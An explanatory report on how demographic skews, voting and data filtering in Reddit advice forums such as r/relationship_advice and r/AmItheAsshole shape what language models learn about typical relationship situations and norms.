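# How skewed advice forums shape what language models learn about typical situations

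## The question and the concepts it needs

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, learn language and much of their information about the world from very large collections of text. Some of that text is an advice corpus, a body of text in which people describe personal problems and others answer or judge them. Most of it comes from online forums, where neither the people who write nor the problems they describe are typical. A model that learns about marriages, flatmates and in-laws partly from these forums may form a distorted picture of how people live together, or how they should.

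*Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) reports that a woman wrote to r/relationship_advice, a large Reddit forum, that her husband monitors her phone, criticizes her friendships and has started to time her trips to the grocery store. The top reply, with a score of 247, called this controlling behavior, told her "You do not need his permission to live your life," and ended by advising her to plan her exit. From thousands of threads like this one, a model could learn how often relationships are like hers and what a person in her position should do, and it can learn one of these well and the other badly.

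### Base rates and norms

A base rate is how common a situation is in a stated population. A norm is a view of what people should or may do in a given situation.

The Pew Research Center measured both for one behavior in an October 2019 survey of 4,860 US adults. Vogels and Anderson (2020), in *Dating and Relationships in the Digital Age*, report that 34% of partnered adults (those married, cohabiting or in a committed relationship) had looked through their current partner's phone without that person's knowledge, yet 70% of all adults called this rarely or never acceptable. The true share who have done it may be higher than 34%, since people tend to under-report behavior that others disapprove of.

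The share depends on the stated population. It was 52% among partnered adults under 30 and 13% among those 65 and older. The share also depends on the exact behavior. Three quarters of partnered adults had given their partner the passcode to their phone, so having access to a partner's phone is ordinary. Searching it in secret is less common. The survey has no figure for a third behavior, a husband monitoring his partner's phone and timing the shopping.

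Suppose someone asks two models about secretly searching a partner's phone. The first answers that about a third of partnered Americans have done it and that couples have no claim to privacy from each other. Its base rate matches the survey, but its norm conflicts with what most respondents believe. The second answers that nearly everyone does it and that nobody should, which fits the majority's norm but gets the base rate far wrong. What people do and what they approve of are easy to confuse because they are correlated. Among partnered adults, 61% of those who found the search acceptable had done it, compared with about one in five of those who did not find it acceptable.

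Being wrong about a frequency is different from being wrong about a norm. A good survey can settle what share of people search their partner's phone and what share disapprove of it. Both shares are frequencies, and a model can be mistaken about either. But a survey can't settle whether people are right to disapprove. Researchers who score a model's norms therefore compare them with the views of a named group. Van Nuenen, for instance, uses the forum's advice as a baseline for measuring distance, and explicitly not as a standard of good advice.

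Advice depends on both beliefs about what is typical and norms about what people should do. A user who types only that her husband went through her phone has left out most of what matters, so an adviser has to guess the rest from what is usually true in such cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wider pattern of control is present in 5 of every 100 marriages where this happens, but in 50 of every 100 forum threads that mention it. An adviser who mistook the forum's rate for the rate among these marriages would overestimate the chance of control tenfold, and would give many couples bad advice even with a sensible norm about leaving controlling partners. An adviser with accurate rates could also give bad advice by recognizing a controlling husband but recommending patience, out of a belief that wives should put up with surveillance.

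### How developers build a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the stages of building an assistant as data collection and curation, pretraining, post-training, integration into a product, release, and monitoring afterwards. Pretraining and post-training are the stages that shape the model itself.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 3.0 for a probability of 0.05. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to lower the penalty. As Barolo explains in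 *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), this process continues over trillions of tokens, and nobody has to label the data because the correct answer is always the next token in the text.

This procedure applies the same penalty for prediction errors to reports and recommendations. When a thread contains a complaint about a husband and then a reply urging the poster to leave him, the model gets better at predicting both. The complaint carries some information about what happens in marriages, while the reply carries some about what people advise.

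Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from Meta, continues an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations, and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, gives Bush's name and dates in office, then stops. A base model that received the woman's post might continue it with a reply, another complaint, or a postscript in which she thanks everyone for their comments.

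Post-training covers the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the model on requests paired with good responses, using the same penalty as before. InstructGPT, an early assistant from OpenAI, needed roughly 13,000 human-written examples, according to Barolo, while newer systems often use millions, many of them machine-written. Whoever writes the example answer to a question about a jealous husband puts a norm into it.

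Preference training comes next. People compare two or more answers to the same request and pick the best one. Developers use these choices to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. In the standard version, if answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the reward model's estimated chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. The assistant being trained then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the assistant directly from the comparisons.

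Lambert notes that fine-tuning pushes the model, token by token, towards one given answer. Preference training works on whole responses and also marks some of them as worse, so it can teach a model what to avoid. Developers now do a good deal of further reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and code. Advice about something like a quarrel over a phone cannot be checked in this way, so it depends more on the preferences of human raters, or of the AI models that sometimes stand in for them.

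### The two forums

Reddit consists of user-run forums called subreddits, whose members write posts, comment on them, and vote posts and comments up or down. Most studies of models and everyday advice use data from two of these forums.

The older one is r/relationship_advice, which has about twelve million members. Ryan Lester founded it in 2009 because users of r/AskReddit, a general question forum, had grown tired of questions about love (Reagle, *A history of the advice genre on Reddit*, 2025). People describe their situation and ask what to do. The forum gives no formal verdict, so a researcher who wants to know what it advises has to construct an answer from the replies and their scores. Van Nuenen collected 32,630 posts from October 2025 to January 2026 and kept the 11,565 that had at least one direct reply written by someone other than the poster, at least 200 characters long and with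 a score of at least 5. He took the highest-scoring such reply as the community's view. In his reading, voters on this forum favor directness and moral certainty, and ambivalent answers lose visibility.

Marc Beaulac, a photographer, started the other forum, r/AmItheAsshole, in 2013. He had to wear a suit at work and wanted to know whether he had been wrong to leave the office air conditioning on and tell a lightly dressed colleague to put on a sweater. He opened the forum because moderators at r/AskReddit kept rejecting the question. It now has about 15 million members. Posters describe a conflict or something they are planning to do, and commenters judge it with one of five labels.

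| Label | Stands for | Who is at fault | Common two-way coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| YTA | You're the asshole | The poster | Poster in the wrong |
| NTA | Not the asshole | The other party | Poster not in the wrong |
| ESH | Everyone sucks here | Everyone involved | Poster in the wrong |
| NAH | No assholes here | No one | Poster not in the wrong |
| INFO | More information needed | No verdict | None |

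The coding by fault follows van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. Many researchers use coarser categories. For example, *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) merges YTA with ESH and NTA with NAH. This simplifies the statistics, but it no longer distinguishes stories in which the other party behaved badly from stories in which nobody did.

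*Structure and dynamics of growing networks of Reddit threads* (2024) notes that the forum's guidelines ask commenters to add a short reason to their label, so the text that reaches a model typically contains both a judgment and its justification. Eighteen hours after a post goes up, a bot attaches the official verdict. According to *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022), the bot takes the label from the single highest-scoring comment. The verdict can therefore differ from the label most commenters chose, although *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (2025) describes it as the judgment most users agreed with. For example, if forty people write YTA and none of their comments scores above 40, while one NTA comment scores 50, the verdict is NTA. Commenters also have a reason to write what voters like, since the author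 of the top comment earns a point towards a joke rank.

The moderators of r/AmItheAsshole insist that it is not an advice forum and delete posts that ask for advice. Reagle reasonably counts it as one because commenters nearly always recommend something along with their judgment. The moderators also forbid stories about romance, sex, health, revenge and violence. The husband who monitors his wife's phone therefore belongs on r/relationship_advice and the thermostat dispute on r/AmItheAsshole, so a researcher's choice of forum limits the situations they will see. According to the bot data in *amitheasshole flairs*, 72% of verdicts between November 2022 and April 2023 were NTA ("not the asshole") and 16% were YTA ("you're the asshole"). These figures don't give a base rate for blame in quarrels at large, because they cover only stories that people chose to submit.

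### From a situation to a piece of advice

Between the events in a marriage and the words on a user's screen lies a chain:

situation → post → replies and votes → training data → base model → assistant → advice

Much of what happens between people's real situations and what a language model learns from advice forums is selection, which here means any step that makes some situations, people or answers more likely than others to end up in the text. Every stage of this process can introduce a skew, or increase or reduce an existing one.

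Most people whose partner glances at their phone never write about it. Those who do are presumably more troubled than the rest and more comfortable using Reddit. The partner doesn't write the post, so even on r/AmItheAsshole, where posters are supposed to present both sides, one person presents them both. This selection of who posts mainly affects base rates, because it determines which situations the text contains and in what proportions.

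Replies and votes have more to do with norms. A minority of members reply, votes rank some replies above others, and a reply of "it depends" may rank low even if many readers privately agree with it.

Developers then decide which websites to include, remove duplicates and filter out harmful content. A filter against abusive language could delete blunt replies and leave polite ones, or delete whole threads about abuse. Developers also add other sources that cover marriage, such as survey reports, novels and counseling manuals, which can dilute the forums' influence.

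At this point in the chain, it is unclear what the base model learns from the mixture. Next-token prediction pulls a model's output towards the frequencies in its text, but how often something appears in threads about marriage can differ from how often it happens in marriages. A model might mistake the first frequency for the second, but it might also have learned from other documents that people seldom post about a quiet evening at home.

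Post-training adds the influence of people who write example answers and raters who compare responses. Their norms may displace the forum's. They may be less likely to correct a base rate, since a rater who compares two kind and well-organized replies may not notice that both assume the same mistaken idea of what husbands are usually like. The forum's preferences can also enter at this stage, because developers can use Reddit upvotes as preference data, as Barolo mentions. A popular reply then reaches the assistant twice, first as text to predict and then as an example of what people prefer.

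The finished product adds parts such as a content filter or web search, and the user adds a message that, like the original post, gives one party's account of a conflict. Skews from different links can cancel. If forum text pulls a model towards "leave him" and raters pull it towards caution, the advice may look moderate while the model still greatly overestimates how many marriages involve controlling behaviour. Moderate advice from the finished product is therefore weak evidence that the earlier links were sound.

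## Who posts, who answers and who votes on advice forums

Surveys disagree about how many Americans use Reddit and so could ask for advice there. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025) draws on a survey of 5,022 US adults from February to June 2025. Tubefilter's *Reddit surges as generation gaps persist in annual survey* (2025) reports Pew's estimate as 26%, up from 22% in an earlier report that Reagle cites. Verasight's *Fewer than half of Americans use Reddit* put the share at 45%, based on a survey of 1,509 adults a few weeks later.

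Pew samples home addresses and lets people answer online, by mail or by phone. Verasight recruits its panel partly online, which probably brings in heavier internet users. Pew also asked about "social media platforms" and Verasight about "websites or apps", so someone who reaches Reddit threads only through a search engine might say no to Pew and yes to Verasight. By either figure, more than half of American adults never use Reddit. Most of the world's couples are missing too, since 97% of Reddit's posts and comments are in English, by one estimate that Reagle cites.

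### Which situations people post

In *Dirty Laundry*, Entwistle, Horn and colleagues analyzed 184,631 posts from r/relationships, which had over three million members at the time and is much like r/relationship_advice. They started with 521,536 posts spanning about twelve years and kept only those by people who had posted there once, so that a few frequent posters could not dominate. They then dropped very short texts and kept posts that users had labeled as about relationships, dating, break-ups or infidelity. Posters usually put ages and genders in the title, as in "I [36/M] and my wife [34/F]", and a program could extract these details for 80% of posters.

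The average poster was 24 years old, while couples who go to professional counseling are 38 to 41 on average. About 5% of posters were under 18, 55% were between 18 and 24, and 36% were between 25 and 34. Only 618 of the 147,795 posters with a known age were 45 or older. Since 96% of the posters were under 35, hardly any can have been with a partner for twenty years.

Men wrote 55% of the posts, although women are usually the ones who seek professional help for a relationship. Entwistle and colleagues suggest that anonymity makes it easier for men to ask. They also concede that Reddit's users have tended to be young and male, so women on the site may be more likely than men to post about a relationship. The study has no data on people who read but never post, so it can't show whether this is the case.

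A program found 25 themes in the posts by looking for words that tend to occur together, such as "money", "pay" and "debt". A post counted as containing a theme if it used enough of that theme's words, and the typical post contained three themes. Heartache appeared in 20% of posts, shared feelings in 19% and communication in 18%. Trust and abuse each appeared in about 12%, money in 5% and housework in 3%. Women wrote somewhat more about abuse, money and housework, and men more about heartache, dating and school, but most of these differences were small.

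These percentages are rough, because the cutoff evidently worked badly for at least one theme. The program found "romantic gestures" in 26% of posts, more than any other theme, even though that theme took up the smallest share of the discussion and Entwistle and colleagues describe it as uncommon.

They compared some of the figures with those for couples in counseling and similar programs, and with surveys of the general population.

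| Problem | r/relationships posts | Couples in counseling or similar programs | General population, past 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse | 12.1% | 1.3% | About 13% of women (World Health Organization); 5–6% of the US population (Centers for Disease Control and Prevention) |
| Communication and conflict | 18% | 27.2% | No figure |
| Family and parenting | 7.1% | 6.6% | No figure |

Entwistle and colleagues conclude that the forum reflects the real prevalence of relationship problems better than counseling does. Their main example is abuse, where the forum percentage is close to the World Health Organization's, but the two percentages measure different things. The forum percentage counts posts by men and women that contain enough words such as "threaten" and "control", no matter when the events took place, while the World Health Organization's counts women who reported abuse within the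 past year. The forum percentage is also about double the US figure, which Entwistle and colleagues cite in their introduction but leave out of this comparison.

Even if r/relationships reflected the rate of abuse perfectly, it would not be a fair sample of relationships. People rarely post there because their relationship is going well, so the posts can't show how common contentment is. But the comparison suggests that replacing forum text with professional text would change the skew and might not remove it. Couples in counseling rarely raise abuse, so a model that learned about relationships from counseling records would probably underestimate it.

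The posters on r/AmItheAsshole seem to be a different group, mostly women and mostly young. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2026) searched 456,200 posts from 2014 to 2022 for statements of the poster's age and gender. It identified 72,921 women (69%) and 32,455 men, and three quarters of these posters were born in 1994 or later. The true share of women could be lower, because only about a quarter of the posts stated both age and gender clearly enough to use, and women may be more likely than men to state them.

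A language model then sorted 36,163 of these posts by the relationship involved. Family accounted for 49%, romance for 28%, friendship for 14%, and work or school for 5%. The moderators' ban on stories about romance has evidently not kept out quarrels between partners. A corpus built from both forums would contain many posts by young men about romantic troubles and by young women about quarrels with relatives, but few from older people in either forum.

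### A few members write most of the text

Participation inequality is the pattern in which a few members of an online community write most of its content. People often summarize it as the 90-9-1 rule, in which 90% of users only read, 9% contribute occasionally and 1% write most of the content. Kim and Noh (2025), in *Disproportionate Voices*, trace the rule to a 2006 article by Nielsen and describe it as not rigorously tested. The rule is hard to test because most datasets don't record people who only read, so researchers can usually measure only how unequally contributions are divided among those who write.

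Traffic figures suggest that most visitors to r/AmItheAsshole write nothing. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* reports that in August 2026 the forum displayed 2.8 million weekly visitors and 130,000 weekly contributions. Even if every contribution came from a different person, fewer than 5% of visitors wrote anything that week. Posting a problem is rarer still. When r/relationship_advice had 2.6 million subscribers, roughly 1,500 people a day posted a problem there, according to MEL Magazine, or about one a day for every 1,700 subscribers.

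The people who post problems are also mostly different from the people who answer them. Of the 2.44 million r/AmItheAsshole users in Hou and colleagues' data, 70% only commented, 21% only posted and 9% did both.

How concentrated the writing is among users depends on the site and the period. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper (2015), in *Wisdom of the Crowd or Wisdom of a Few?*, asked how few active users produce half of a site's content. Kim and Noh measured the share of comments written by the top 10% of 6.2 million commenters on Naver News, South Korea's largest news aggregator. Machado, Pacheco and colleagues (2025), in *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities*, used every Reddit comment from 2021, month by month, with about ten million commenters each month.

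| Site and period | Most active writers | Share of content | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, New Orleans, three years to 2008 | About 7% | 50% | Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper |
| Twitter, three months of 2009 | 2.4% | 50% | Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper |
| Naver News comments, 2008–2020 | 10% | 50% | Kim and Noh |
| Reddit comments, single months of 2021 | 20% | 84% | Machado and colleagues |

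The table does not rank the sites, because the figures depend on the length of the period studied. On Twitter, 5.8% of active users wrote half of the tweets in a single week, but only 2.4% did over three months. The share falls because occasional users keep adding to the total while much the same core keeps writing. None of these figures is as extreme as 1% of users writing most of the content, but they all leave out silent readers, and counting them would make the inequality larger.

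Machado and colleagues found that about half of Reddit's commenters wrote only one comment in a month, and that comments were spread less evenly among commenters in larger forums. In smaller subreddits, 40% of commenters might produce 60% of the comments, while in larger ones 20% or fewer often do. They fitted the formula C = U + 0.33 × U^1.27, where U is the number of people who comment in a month and C is the number of comments. By this formula, a forum with 1,000 commenters would have about 3 comments per person, and one with 100,000 would have about 8. Most of the extra comments come from the most active members. Simulations that shuffled commenters among forums did not reproduce the pattern, so it isn't just a result of larger forums having more chances to include a few very active people. Some of the concentration comes from bots, including accounts with around ten million comments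 in a month.

Machado and colleagues give no separate figure for advice forums, but r/relationship_advice and r/AmItheAsshole are both large, so they are probably among the more unequal forums. *Multi-layer network analysis of deliberation in an online discussion platform* (2024) suggests that a forum's group of very active commenters may also stop growing. Over eight weeks, the number of these commenters was similar across 72 subreddits, regardless of how many subscribers they had. r/MadeMeSmile, which collects cheerful pictures and videos, and the political forum r/neoliberal each had about 2,000 people who wrote 16 or more comments. If advice forums follow this pattern, r/relationship_advice gained many readers and occasional commenters but few regular advisers as it grew from 2.6 million members to about twelve million.

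When a few people write most of the comments, they distort the content only if they differ from other commenters, as they do on Naver News. Kim and Noh used a language model to classify a 1% sample of comments there as civil, uncivil (rude or insulting) or hateful (derogatory about a social group).

| Commenters, by number of comments | Civil | Uncivil | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active 40% | 61% | 33% | 6% |
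| Top 10%, excluding the top 1% | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| Top 1% | 40% | 45% | 15% |

The gap was especially wide under political news, and people who argue about politics may behave differently from people who give strangers marriage advice. The study also can't show whether hostile people comment more or frequent commenting makes people hostile. Frequent writers don't differ from occasional ones in every respect. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper found no strong correlation between how much Amazon's film reviewers wrote and how helpful readers rated their reviews. None of these studies tests whether frequent commenters recommend leaving a partner more often than occasional ones do, which would be the important comparison for advice forums.

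### What votes lift to the top

Votes determine which replies readers see first, and developers have also used them to choose training text. Pirate Wires' *Is Technology Destroying Marriage?* (2025) interviewed George Shao, a computer science student at the University of Waterloo, and reports that he took the most upvoted comments on every r/relationship_advice post since 2010 and used AI to sort them by the kind of advice they gave. The share advising people to end the relationship or cut contact rose to about half. Advice to set boundaries or get therapy also became more common, while advice to communicate, compromise or give each other space declined. Levkoff's *Should you trust Reddit relationship advice?* reports that the analysis covered 1.1 million comments over 15 years and that more than half advised ending the relationship.

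Neither account names the AI model, defines the categories or reports how often the model's labels agreed with a human reader's. A comment such as "tell him you'll leave if he does it again" could count as advice to break up or as advice to set a boundary. A trend this large would probably still appear despite much mislabeling, as long as the errors were similar across the years, but the exact figure of one half is less reliable.

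The rise may also have occurred because posters bring worse situations than they did in 2010, because commenters have become less patient with bad partners, or because voters' preferences changed while the comments stayed the same. Shao counted only highly upvoted comments, so his figures don't distinguish voters' preferences from commenters' views. Doing so would require counting the low-scoring comments on the same posts. If half of those also recommend a break-up, voting doesn't explain why this advice is common among the top comments.

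Some of the examples in Pirate Wires would get the same answer almost anywhere, such as the boyfriend who stole the money his partner was saving for vet bills. Others are less clear. A 23-year-old man wrote that his girlfriend of two years was struggling with anxiety and depression and that he had begun to feel more like her father than her boyfriend, and every comment advised breaking up. A handful of striking threads can't show how many posts resemble each case, and without knowing that, nobody can say whether half is too much.

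About half of the direct replies to posts on r/AmItheAsshole contain a verdict, so researchers can compare what commenters think with the verdicts that voters favor. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) covers over 7 million verdicts, given between 2013 and April 2020 on 102,998 posts. Commenters found the poster not at fault (NTA or NAH) in 59.4% of verdicts and at fault (YTA or ESH) in 36.0%, and asked for more information in 4.5%. Busy threads contribute heavily to these totals, since only about one post in ten drew 50 or more verdicts for or against the poster.

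The forum's official verdicts, which follow the top comment, look more lenient. In the bot data from 2022 and 2023, 72% were NTA, even without counting NAH. This can happen even if voters don't prefer leniency, because picking one comment per post turns a modest majority into a large one. If 60% of the commenters on every post said NTA and the top comment always came from the larger group, every official verdict would be NTA, and the record would not show that 40% disagreed. The dates may also explain part of the gap. In Hou and colleagues' sample, which covers 2018 to 2022, 70% of comments cleared the poster, so commenters themselves may have become more lenient, but that sample includes only commenters who had stated their age and gender in a post of their own.

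*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* summarizes earlier research by Candia and colleagues, which found that men and older people were more likely to be judged negatively, and that stories about relationships and work often drew more support. Hou and colleagues offer a partial explanation. After allowing for a post's topic, length and score, they found that commenters were 3.2 percentage points more likely to clear a poster of their own gender. The difference was 5.4 points when the other party in the conflict was of the other gender. Commenters were also more lenient towards posters close to their own age, and this effect was stronger among younger commenters.

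These preferences matter more when one group does most of the judging. Women wrote 81% of the comments in this sample, so a post by a woman got 82% of its comments from people of her own gender, while a post by a man got only 20%. Multiplying that 62-point difference by the 3.2-point effect gives a gap of about 2 points in how often commenters clear women and men. If men fare much worse than women, most of the difference must therefore come from something else, such as the conduct they describe. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone with more than 100 comments because a few very active users dominate the forum. Their result describes ordinary commenters and may not hold for the most active ones.

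### Invented and machine-written posts

Some of the situations people post about never happened. Posters are anonymous and nobody can check their stories, and a dramatic story can reach a very large audience. Reagle describes podcasts with hundreds of thousands of subscribers that retell Reddit posts, and a TikTok channel with 3.5 million followers on which a synthetic voice reads them out. These narrations are easy to make, and people publish tutorials on how to do it. Someone who invents a post may not earn any money from the retellings, but may enjoy the attention.

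Pirate Wires reports complaints from Reddit users that AI-generated posts, written to attract engagement, have made r/relationship_advice more inflammatory. One user parodied these posts by inventing an 18-year-old who says her 46-year-old fiancé is the kindest man, except that he keeps breaking her wrists. The article's author judged that a top comment with 14,000 upvotes was almost certainly machine-written based on its phrasing, which is weak evidence because people can write that way too. These are all impressions, and the share of invented posts would be hard to measure reliably because a competent invention looks like a true story.

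An invented post distorts a corpus's evidence about how common a situation is more than its evidence about how people think it should be handled. If someone makes up a husband who times his wife's shopping trips, the corpus gains a controlling husband who doesn't exist, but the replies still record what people would advise a woman in that position, as long as people wrote them. A machine-written reply to a true story mainly distorts the evidence about advice, and a later model trained on the thread will learn partly from an earlier model.

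Votes rank the replies, but when people invent stories, votes on old posts can also affect which situations appear in new ones. Someone who makes up a story to be popular will presumably imitate stories that did well before, and those with a clear villain do well on these forums.

### How readers misjudge what is common

Forum readers can mistake what they see for what is typical. *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks* (Lerman, Yan and Wu, 2015) shows how a rare behavior can look common to most members of a network. In its smallest example, 3 of 14 people have some trait. If those three are the best connected, each of the other eleven sees the trait in at least half of their contacts. If three less connected people have it instead, nobody gets this impression.

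The effect can be very large. In simulated networks of 10,000 members, a few of whom had a great many connections, a trait that only 5% of members had could appear in a majority of the contacts of 60–80% of members. Lerman and colleagues also assigned a trait to 20% of the blogs in a real network of linked political blogs, favoring the well-connected ones, and found that as many as 60–70% of blogs had mostly neighbors with the trait. Because the researchers assigned the traits, the results show what a network's structure makes possible, not how often people are fooled. The researchers suggest that the effect may help explain why adolescents overestimate how much their friends drink, and why people come to accept a rare behavior as a norm.

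Advice forums don't depend on friendships, but prolific commenters can have a similar effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forum has 1,000 commenters and 50 of them always recommend leaving. If these 50 write 40 comments each and the other 950 each write one comment urging patience, then 2,000 of the 2,950 comments recommend leaving. A reader judging by the comments would estimate that 68% of commenters favor leaving, when only 5% do. Votes could correct this if other members downvoted the 50, or make it worse if readers enjoy blunt replies. Participation on real forums is unequal enough to produce this kind of error, but only if frequent commenters hold different views from the rest, and whether they do on advice forums is unknown. None of these studies measured how common forum readers think controlling husbands or break-ups are.

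*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* gives more direct evidence that seeing other people's verdicts changes a reader's own. In its experiment, 2,159 participants each judged two dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole and stated how confident they were. Some then saw what share of the forum's commenters agreed and disagreed with them, but none of the arguments. A control group instead selected topics for each dilemma. Everyone then judged the same dilemmas again. Among those who saw the split, 15.9% of judgments weakened, meaning that the person changed the verdict or lost confidence, compared with 5.3% in the control group. Confidence also rose more often among those who saw the split, in 25.9% of the cases where it could still rise, compared with 8.6% in the control group.

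Most participants who saw the split kept both their verdict and their confidence. But seeing a percentage alone led some to change one or both, and that percentage described only the people who had chosen to comment. Reddit readers also see arguments and scores, and can then comment and vote themselves, so a skew in the early replies may carry over into later ones.

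## How forum text gets into training data

A thread from r/relationship_advice can reach a training corpus through a crawler (a program that downloads web pages), a bulk archive of Reddit, or a paid license. Developers then throw away most of what they gather, decide how much weight to give the rest, and sometimes have another model rewrite it. Most companies keep these steps secret. The path from forum to corpus is easiest to follow for the OLMo models, because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes their training data.

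### From a web page to a corpus

Developers get most of their text from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of the web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts its size at over 300 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion added each month, and notes that the archive omits pages that require a login. This excludes much of social media, but anyone can read most Reddit threads without an account.

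*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2 turned web crawls from mid-2013 to the end of 2024 into training data for a recent family of models.

| Step | Web documents left | Possible effect on advice threads |
|---|---|---|
| Raw crawls | 252.6 billion | None yet |
| Filters for adult sites, length, symbols, repetition, spam and language | 38.7 billion | Very short threads and those not in English disappear |
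| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion | A page that the crawler saved ten times counts once |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion | A post that another site copied counts once |
| Removal of long repeated passages | 9.7 billion | Quoted posts and moderators' standard notices shrink |
| Selection by topic and quality | 3.15 billion | Some threads disappear and others count several times |

The adult-content filter works on web addresses. Reddit puts words from a post's title into the post's address, so the filter could remove a thread with a sexual word in its title and keep a similar thread with a milder title. Filtering by address removed less than 1% of the documents, so this probably matters little overall.

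Removing copies has a larger effect, and it reduces the extra weight that popular stories get from being reprinted. If fifty websites reprint a dramatic post word for word, the corpus keeps about one copy, the same as for a post that nobody noticed. But a retelling in new words stays in the corpus, because the program treats two documents as near-copies only if they share roughly 80% of their short word sequences. Someone who retells a Reddit story for a new audience may well change enough of the wording to fall below that threshold.

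### How topic and quality change the mixture

Ai2 then used a program to sort the remaining pages into 24 topics. Advice threads presumably belong mostly under "Social Life", the topic the program identified least accurately. In a test on 20,000 pages, 39% of the pages it put under "Social Life" belonged elsewhere, and it missed 35% of the pages that did belong there.

Ai2 trained many small models on different mixtures of topics and used the results to calculate which mixture would give the best benchmark scores. The benchmarks gave priority to science, medicine, mathematics and code, and the resulting mixture contained far more science and software text than the web does, which left less room for other topics. Because the mixture was chosen for its benchmark scores, the method doesn't ensure a fair sample of marriages or quarrels.

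Within each topic, Ai2 discarded the 40% of text with the lowest quality scores and repeated the highest-scoring 5% up to seven times. One thread about a jealous husband could therefore appear seven times in the training data and another not at all, depending on how they were written.

A quality filter alone can also change the mix of topics. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) applied two popular filters to a cleaned sample of Common Crawl in which Social Life made up 4.8% of the text. The FineWeb-Edu filter, which scores pages for educational value, reduced this to 1.3%. The filter from DCLM, an open project for comparing ways to select training data, left it at 4.4%. Two developers who start from the same crawl can therefore get very different amounts of text about relationships. These figures are for a broad topic, though, and the share of forum threads within it could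 have changed differently.

OLMo 2, the previous generation of Ai2's models, relied on the DCLM filter. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, list a pretraining mix of 3.9 trillion tokens, of which 95% are web pages from DCLM and the rest are code, academic papers, mathematics and encyclopedias. The list has no entry for Reddit, which made up about 3% of Dolma, an older Ai2 corpus. But *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) found that the DCLM filter favors question-and-answer sites and increases the share of sites such as reddit.com. The forum text is still in the mix, counted as web pages, so the list doesn't show how much of it there is.

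### How Reddit's taste spreads to other text

Reddit users have also influenced which pages from the rest of the web end up in training data. The clearest example is GPT-2, a 2019 model for which OpenAI collected web pages linked on Reddit. According to EleutherAI's *OpenWebText2*, a later reconstruction of that corpus, OpenAI kept links from posts with a score of at least 3 and treated the score as a sign of quality. GPT-2 learned from the linked pages rather than the discussions about them. The corpus could therefore include a newspaper column on divorce because a few Reddit users liked it and leave out a counseling leaflet that nobody had shared.

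Newer quality filters use a less direct method. The developer trains a small program to tell examples of good text from ordinary web text by their words. The program then scores every page by how much it resembles the good examples. Ettinger and colleagues followed DCLM in using ELI5 as part of the good text. ELI5 is a collection of questions and answers from r/explainlikeimfive, a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations. The other good examples came from collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, many of them machine-written.

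Such a filter affects pages unrelated to Reddit. A marriage counselor's website that answers common questions in plain, friendly paragraphs will probably score higher than an equally sound essay in an academic style. A diary entry about an uneventful week of marriage would probably score low because it doesn't resemble an explanation or a chatbot's answer. If that happens often, the filter removes some of the text that could have shown a model what ordinary relationships are like.

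Members of r/explainlikeimfive reward clear explanations of things like inflation or thunder. A page can explain clearly why a couple should stay together or why they should part, so the filter doesn't necessarily spread the views of r/relationship_advice. It might still favor confident advice over hesitant advice, since explanations tend to sound confident. A simple way to test whether it favors particular recommendations would be to score matched pages that differ only in what they recommend, but none of these papers reports such a test.

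### What filters against harmful text remove

Many developers also filter out hateful, abusive or sexual text. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audits four such filters on English sentences from Common Crawl that mention a gender or a region of origin. Two are word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual terms, and the other two are trained classifiers.

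The list of sexual terms produced the largest differences. It flagged 61% of the sentences mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men. It also flagged 77% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. The list of slurs flagged sentences mentioning transgender people slightly less often than those mentioning cisgender people.

This comparison includes only sentences flagged by at least one of the four filters. Among them, sexual vocabulary was more often the reason when the sentence was about women, but that doesn't show that filters remove a larger share of all text about women. The audit also recorded whom each sentence mentions, not who wrote it, so it can't establish whose writing the filters remove.

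Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. The researchers had deliberately picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this figure isn't the filters' error rate. Still, some flags were plainly mistakes, such as one classifier's flag on a sentence about how doctors examine a wart. The students said they kept some sentences because they were first-person testimony, as most advice posts are.

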